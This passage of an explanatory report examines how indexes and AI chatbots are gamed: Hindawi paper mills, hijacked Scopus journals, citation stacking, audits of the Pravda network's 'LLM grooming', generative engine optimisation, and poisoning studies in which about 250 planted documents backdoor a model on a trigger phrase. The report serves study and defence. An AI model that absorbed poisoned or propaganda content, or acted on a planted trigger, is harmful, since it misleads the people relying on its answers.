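- offer a way to settle disputes with publishers it has manually excluded from the index.

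The first rule would stop Google from doing what OpenAI may be doing for its partners. Some respondents wanted the rule to mention AI licensing deals by name, but the CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), which explains the decision, says the wording already covers them. It also sets a standard of 14 business days for answering reconsideration requests. By comparison, NLM has 30 days to decide on a second review, and Clarivate has no deadline.

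Several publishers asked the CMA to extend the right of appeal beyond manual exclusions, and it refused. If Google's software stops choosing a newspaper's story for AI Overviews, the newspaper can only send feedback about how a ranking change has harmed a market. A complaint solely about its own position relative to a competitor doesn't count. Google must pass the feedback on to the CMA once 50 publishers have complained about the same change within 30 business days. Brands with the same owner count separately, so a chain with 50 local titles could reach the threshold alone, while an independent newspaper would need 49 other publishers to complain as well.

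The CMA also dropped its proposal for an initial independent audit of Google's compliance, which Google had called unnecessary. Instead, Google will submit an implementation plan and regular reports. The CMA can still investigate or commission an expert report later.

A second set of rules, in the CMA's *Publisher CR Notice*, came into force on December 3. The rules let publishers withhold their pages from Google's AI and require Google to take reasonable steps to credit publishers accurately. According to the CMA's short guide, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must explain how it selects content for attribution and how publishers can report a missing or inaccurate credit. These attribution requirements would help if an AI Overview used the newspaper's report and credited the aggregator, but not if Google never selected the report.

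Google must also give publishers figures on how often their pages appear in its AI features and how often people click them. It had started testing such reports in June, broken down by page and country, according to InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026). The newspaper could therefore learn whether the pool story appeared, which is more than it can learn from OpenAI's or Anthropic's training summaries. The figures won't show why a page didn't appear.

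These rules bind only Google, so they give sites no rights against ChatGPT, Copilot or Perplexity. The ranking rules also don't cover the Gemini app, because it is outside Google's general search service. A site owner can check whether Bing has indexed a page, but not whether ChatGPT retrieved it and then linked to something else. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026) made the broader objection that the draft rules did not address the causes of Google's market power.

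Aral and colleagues propose an appeal that, unlike the British procedure, could cover choices made by software. On subjects such as public health and emergencies, AI answers would have to show a minimum number of varied links, and there would be a fast-track appeal when a system consistently cites authoritative sources too rarely. But someone would have to decide which sources are authoritative, and an unrated regional newspaper might not qualify.

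## Attempts to game inclusion: field cases and attack tests

Scholarly indexes have the longest experience of gaming, because researchers need indexed papers for jobs and promotions, and some will pay for them.

### Special issues at Hindawi

A special issue is a set of papers on one theme, often overseen by an outside academic as guest editor, who typically chooses the reviewers and decides what to accept. Clarivate assesses a whole journal for Web of Science and then indexes what the journal publishes, so a dishonest guest editor can get papers into the database without anyone at Clarivate reading them. The weakness is in the rule requiring effective peer review, because Clarivate's editors can only check compliance properly after the papers have appeared.

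This happened on a large scale at Hindawi, an open-access publisher that Wiley bought in 2021. Some editors worked with paper mills and skipped peer review, according to Open Scholarship's *Paper mill journals delisted from Web of Science, DOAJ* (2023), which summarises Retraction Watch's reporting. In March 2023 Clarivate announced that it had removed more than 50 journals from Web of Science. Times Higher Education's *Nineteen Hindawi journals delisted by Clarivate's Web of Science* (2023) cites an analysis of the revised list that found about 82 titles gone, 19 of them from Hindawi. The 82 may include journals that had closed or merged. Hindawi had 268 journals, but these 19 published half of its content, according to the Journalology newsletter's *Delisted*. DOAJ also dropped ten of them.

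Clarivate found the journals by screening its whole list. It identified more than 500 journals of concern and delisted about a tenth of them after review, according to the University of Hong Kong's post *Extensive updates of indexed journal list on Web of Science*. Retraction Watch had already reported six months earlier that Hindawi would retract more than 500 papers because of peer-review rings, and the publisher retracted over 8,000 in 2023. The screening therefore helped identify the worst-affected journals, but long after many of the papers had been indexed.

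### Hijacked journals in Scopus

A journal hijacker copies a real journal's title, ISSN and other details, sets up a website in its name and charges authors to publish there. *Journal hijacking* (Abalkina, 2025) dates the first documented cases to about 2011. Hijackers can get into an index without meeting its criteria because staff evaluate the real journal once and afterwards recognise it by its title and ISSN.

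Scopus, Elsevier's citation database, is among the databases most affected by hijacked journals. Abalkina (2024), in *Challenges posed by hijacked journals in Scopus*, identified at least 67 that had entered it since 2013. In 33 cases, Scopus indexed the hijacker's papers as if they came from the real journal. In 23, the journal's profile linked to the hijacker's website, and in 11, both happened. Some of the papers then spread from Scopus to ORCID, a registry of researchers and their publications, and to the World Health Organization's database of Covid research.

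Abalkina, an outsider, discovered much of this. She told Retraction Watch that she detected her first case in 2020, after the fake version of *Talent Development and Excellence* published plagiarised papers that turned up in Scopus. She and Retraction Watch keep a public list of hijacked journals, which had a little over 100 entries in May 2022 and has since passed 400.

Seadle reports in *Hijackers target Scopus* that Scopus responded in December 2023 by deleting its links to every journal's homepage. This stopped hijackers from using those links, as they had in 34 of the 67 cases, but also made honest journals harder to find. It did not address the 44 cases in which Scopus had indexed the hijackers' papers.

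### Citation stacking

In citation stacking, the editors or authors of one journal load their articles with references to another journal's recent papers in order to raise its impact factor. The impact factor for 2010, for instance, is

IF = (citations in 2010 to papers from 2008 and 2009) / (articles published in 2008 and 2009)

Phil Davis reported in The Scholarly Kitchen in 2012 that a 2010 review in *Medical Science Monitor* cited 490 papers, 445 of them from another journal, *Cell Transplantation*. All 445 were published in 2008 or 2009. A journal that published 200 articles in those two years and received 600 citations to them would have an impact factor of 3.0, and one such review would raise it to 5.2.

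Davis found the pattern by counting references, which anyone with access to the article could do. Thomson Reuters, then the owner of Web of Science, withheld both journals' impact factors that June. Clarivate still uses this penalty. Library Learning Space notes that the company can suppress a journal from its yearly citation report, which leaves the journal without a published score but doesn't necessarily remove its papers from the index. Editors who spread the same number of references over fifty articles would be much harder to catch.

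### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to game inclusion in AI search is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers into dozens of languages. Viginum, a French agency that tracks foreign disinformation, traced the sites to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

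Hardly anyone reads the articles; one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project therefore suspected that the articles were meant for crawlers and chatbots, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". The volume of articles and the tiny readership are consistent with that suspicion, but a contractor paid by the article could also have produced them.

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, tested the network's effect on chatbots for NewsGuard, which sells AI companies data for catching such stories. They put 15 false stories from the network to each of ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the story was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce propaganda. The chatbots repeated the story in 33.55% of the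 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no useful response in the rest. Fifty-six answers linked to the network's articles. The AI Incident Database reprints the full report.

A few weeks later, researchers at the universities of Manchester and Bern got a much lower figure. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site.

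### Why one audit found 33% and the other 5%

The wording of the questions explains much of the gap. All 13 of the Manchester and Bern questions were neutral, such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" NewsGuard also asked *why* he had banned it, and six of its ten chatbots then repeated the story as fact. (He hadn't. The app was never available in Ukraine.)

NewsGuard's propaganda requests had an even larger effect. A NewsGuard researcher gave the German broadcaster DW an unpublished figure, which Walter and Muros (2025), in *How do I spot errors in AI chatbots?*, report as wrong answers to neutral or leading prompts in about 16% "of all cases". The phrase has two possible meanings:

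- If 16% of the 300 neutral and leading answers were wrong, that makes 48. The other 103 wrong answers came from the 150 propaganda requests, a rate of 69%.
- If the wrong neutral and leading answers made up 16% of all 450, that makes 72. The other 79 came from the propaganda requests, a rate of 53%.

On either reading, more than half the failures came from the one-third of prompts that asked for propaganda. NewsGuard defends such prompts in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* as "a feature, not a bug", since some people do use chatbots this way. That is a good reason to test them, but a user who asks for an article about a false story has already supplied the story, so the answer shows very little about whether the Pravda network got its pages into a training corpus or retrieval index.

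The two teams also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. NewsGuard tested six chatbots that the other team did not, and it doesn't publish results by chatbot, so nobody can recalculate its figure for the four that both teams tested. Timing may also have mattered. Five of the 13 questions came from stories that NewsGuard had described publicly in March, so the companies had more than six weeks to fix those answers before the second team ran its test on April 22.

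The audits agree much more closely on links, which are better evidence of what is in a retrieval index. Chatbots linked to Pravda sites in 12% of the answers NewsGuard collected and 8% of the others. So the audits disagree mainly about how chatbots handle a false story, and only slightly about how often they find the network's pages.

The 8% is also less reliable than 416 answers would suggest. Five questions produced all 34 references to Pravda sites. Copilot made 28 of them and Grok made six, while ChatGPT and Gemini made none. For three of the questions, Copilot referred to a Pravda site all eight times it was asked. Repeating a question mostly showed that the chatbot was consistent, and a different set of 13 questions could easily have doubled or halved the rate.

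### Newer tests

In July 2026 NewsGuard worked with the American broadcaster NPR on another test, this time without prompts that requested propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes how six chatbots were asked about 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran, once in neutral terms and once as if the story were true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. They did not challenge them at all in 12 of 180 answers, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. The remaining answers were muddled, for instance repeating the claim at length and doubting it only near the end. The failure rate is therefore about 7%, or about 25% if muddled answers count as failures.

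NPR also tested ordinary search engines, which the 2025 audits had not. It counted a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood, which happened in 18 of 120 searches. By this measure, chatbots did better than ordinary search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse than both.

In the largest test, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Princeton researchers Greene and Shapiro (2026) used software to write 6,000 questions based on Kremlin propaganda and news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Even when the questions were based on propaganda, the answers agreed with it less than 10% of the time, and they agreed less often for ordinary questions. Different models did best on different measures. For example, Gemini never cited Kremlin sites, while Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's version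 of events.

Two other reports give far higher numbers. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, warned in *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) that most answers about international conflicts cited propaganda. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) puts the share at 57%. That figure counts any answer that cites a state-aligned source, including one that cites the Russian defence ministry to report what it claims.

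The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which compiles lists of risky sites, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only about stories that Kremlin-aligned sites covered and mainstream outlets didn't. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), both models repeated the claim in about 70% of answers, including answers that attributed it to Russia or rebutted it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (roughly 20% of all its answers), and Mistral did so in 48% (roughly 34% of all its answers).

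| Test | Questions | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 false stories, asked neutrally, as if true and as requests for propaganda | Repeating the story, even with a caveat | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 neutral questions | Confirming the story | 5% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, 2026 | 15 false stories, asked neutrally and as if true | Never challenging the story | 7% |
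| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | Thousands, written by software from propaganda | Agreeing with the propaganda | Under 10% |
| GDI, 2026 | Only stories that mainstream outlets hadn't covered | Presenting the story as true | 20% and 34% |

The 2026 results support the lower of the two original figures for most questions people ask. But GDI's rates for obscure stories are several times higher, so the results don't show that the problem is small everywhere.

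### Data voids

A data void is a subject on which so little reliable material exists that poor sources dominate search results. Alyukov and colleagues think data voids explain their results better than grooming does. They argue that if the network had influenced the chatbots generally, its sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. The sites appeared only in answers to questions about narrow claims, such as whether the Pentagon runs 13 biological laboratories in Armenia, and not in answers to any of the three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine.

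Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues found that models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the others, Abu-Fadel reports. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to disprove, so their articles may not account for the whole difference.

But the data void and grooming explanations are compatible, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids whether or not it aims to. Alyukov and colleagues answer that a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, while the Pravda sites translate everything. That is evidence against careful targeting but not against flooding, which would also work only where there was nothing better to find. In *AI and Data Voids* (2025), Sadeghi, who co-wrote the NewsGuard report, later described propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information, which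 is close to the view of Alyukov and colleagues.

The distinction matters for the remedy, and GDI tested one by giving Claude a blocklist of 191 sites. Without the blocklist, these sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it they appeared for one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other), though the sample is too small to detect a modest effect. The result is still plausible, because a blocklist removes bad pages without supplying a good one, and other sites may carry the same claim. GDI had proposed such lists as a possible solution, so it had no obvious reason to want this outcome.

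Data voids can also exist for local news. If a regional newspaper blocks AI search crawlers, a prankster's page claiming that the town council sold the swimming pool to a casino might be the only account a chatbot finds. The prankster could mislead the chatbot without publishing 3.6 million articles.

### Writing pages for chatbots to cite

Companies also want chatbots to mention them, and marketing firms sell this service under names such as "generative engine optimisation". Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this in 2023. They gave a language model several search results for each question, rewrote one of the pages, and measured how much of the answer drew on that page and how early in the answer that material appeared. Adding quotations, statistics and references to sources increased a page's visibility by up to 40%. Stuffing it with keywords, an old trick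 for search engines, didn't help.

The effect was strongest for pages that started low in the results. Adding references to sources more than doubled the visibility of pages in fifth place, while pages in first place lost nearly a third of theirs on average. This could help a small publisher with good material, such as the newspaper with the pool story, but also a dishonest one, since the measure of visibility doesn't depend on whether the statistics are true. The experiment began with pages that the search had already found, so it doesn't show that rewriting gets a page into the index. If every competitor added statistics, much of the advantage would presumably disappear.

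Companies may get more from pages on other people's websites than from pages on their own. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) reports that about 82% of classified citations in AI answers about brands went to sites not classified as brands' own. In a separate set of Polish answers, four recruitment sites together received 637 citations, compared with 297 for the Polish Wikipedia. The researchers picked out those four, so they aren't typical, and the study didn't test whether anyone had written pages to influence the answers. The results do suggest that a company trying to do so would use job sites, directories and reviews, where the text can look independent.

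### Poisoning a training corpus

Data poisoning means planting material in a training corpus to change how a model behaves. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated that they could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large public image datasets for about $60. Many such datasets are lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after the dataset's makers check it and before a developer downloads it. The datasets were vulnerable because their makers approved addresses rather than contents, much as Scopus approved a title and an ISSN.

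Publishing a digital fingerprint of each file lets developers notice any change. This is a good defence, but it also leads them to reject pages that have changed for innocent reasons, such as a correction or a new advertisement.

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how much planted text an attack needs. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and found in 2025 that about 250 documents were enough at every size. The attack worked about as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text and the planted documents were a far smaller share of it. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models safer.

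The attack only made the model produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase. The researchers put the documents straight into the corpus, so they didn't test whether a crawler would fetch them or a quality classifier would let them through. The experiment also doesn't show that 250 articles could make a model believe a false story about Ukraine. An unusual phrase has no other text to compete with, whereas a claim about the war competes with thousands of accurate reports. In that respect the planted phrase resembles a data void that the attacker has created.

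Routine checks of random samples can expose a bad filter rule, but they would probably miss an attack of this size. In a corpus of 3.15 billion web documents, like the one for *Olmo 3*, 250 planted documents would be one in every 12.6 million. An auditor who read 2,000 random documents would have about one chance in 6,300 of seeing any of them.

The Pravda network's chances of influencing a training corpus are harder to judge. Duplicate removal should discard many of its copies, though not necessarily translations into other languages. Common Crawl's ranking gives little weight to 150 obscure sites that link to one another. None of the audits of the network examined a training corpus, and the Manchester and Bern test didn't control whether the chatbots searched, so the answers don't show whether a false claim came from training data or from search. Asking the same questions with search switched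 off would separate the two.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers already remove the network's domains before training and also filter Russian text by topic. Their stated reason is that Russian law suppresses dissent, so Russian pages on some subjects mostly give the state's view. This reasoning is sound, but a topic filter can't easily distinguish state media from the scarcer work of exiled Russian journalists writing about the same war.

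### Does publishing the rules help cheats?

Published rules can help people cheat. A spammer, for example, can add full stops to meet a punctuation threshold. Secrecy would make this harder, and companies can reasonably give that as a reason for not publishing their criteria.

But most cheats in scholarly indexes hardly needed the published criteria. Hindawi's dishonest editors needed authority over a special issue, and journal hijackers needed an ISSN, which any library catalogue lists. Citation stackers did use a published formula, but a journal's editors would have guessed without it that more citations help.

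Keeping the rules secret has also failed to prevent gaming. Google has never published its full ranking formula, yet Viginum found the Pravda network using search engine optimisation to raise its sites in the results. AI companies don't publish how their systems choose citations, but Aggarwal's team worked out what helps by changing pages and looking at the answers. Anyone can do the same, because the answers are public. A marketing firm can afford thousands of trials and a regional newspaper can't, so secrecy may well put honest publishers at the greater disadvantage.

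Openness also helped to catch several of the cheats. Abalkina could find hijacked papers because Scopus shows what it has indexed, and Davis could count the references in a published review. According to infoDOCKET's *Fast growing open access journals stripped of coveted impact factors* (2023), Clarivate at first kept secret the names of the journals it delisted in 2023, but confirmed 21 of them to the journal *Science* once reports had begun to circulate.

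The case for keeping test questions secret is stronger. After NPR told Microsoft which searches had failed, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for those searches. That protects people who type those exact words but doesn't show that Bing would handle the next false story any better. Auditors can publish their method and some examples and withhold the rest, or they can write new questions for every round, as Greene and Shapiro's software can. An index could likewise publish its criteria without announcing which special issues its editors will read next.

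These cases are a biased sample because they include only attempts that somebody noticed. Cheats who succeeded without being caught are missing, whether the rules were open or secret. A developer could get better evidence by paying two groups of testers to get bad pages past the same filter, showing the rules to only one group, and comparing how many pages each group got through and how long it took.
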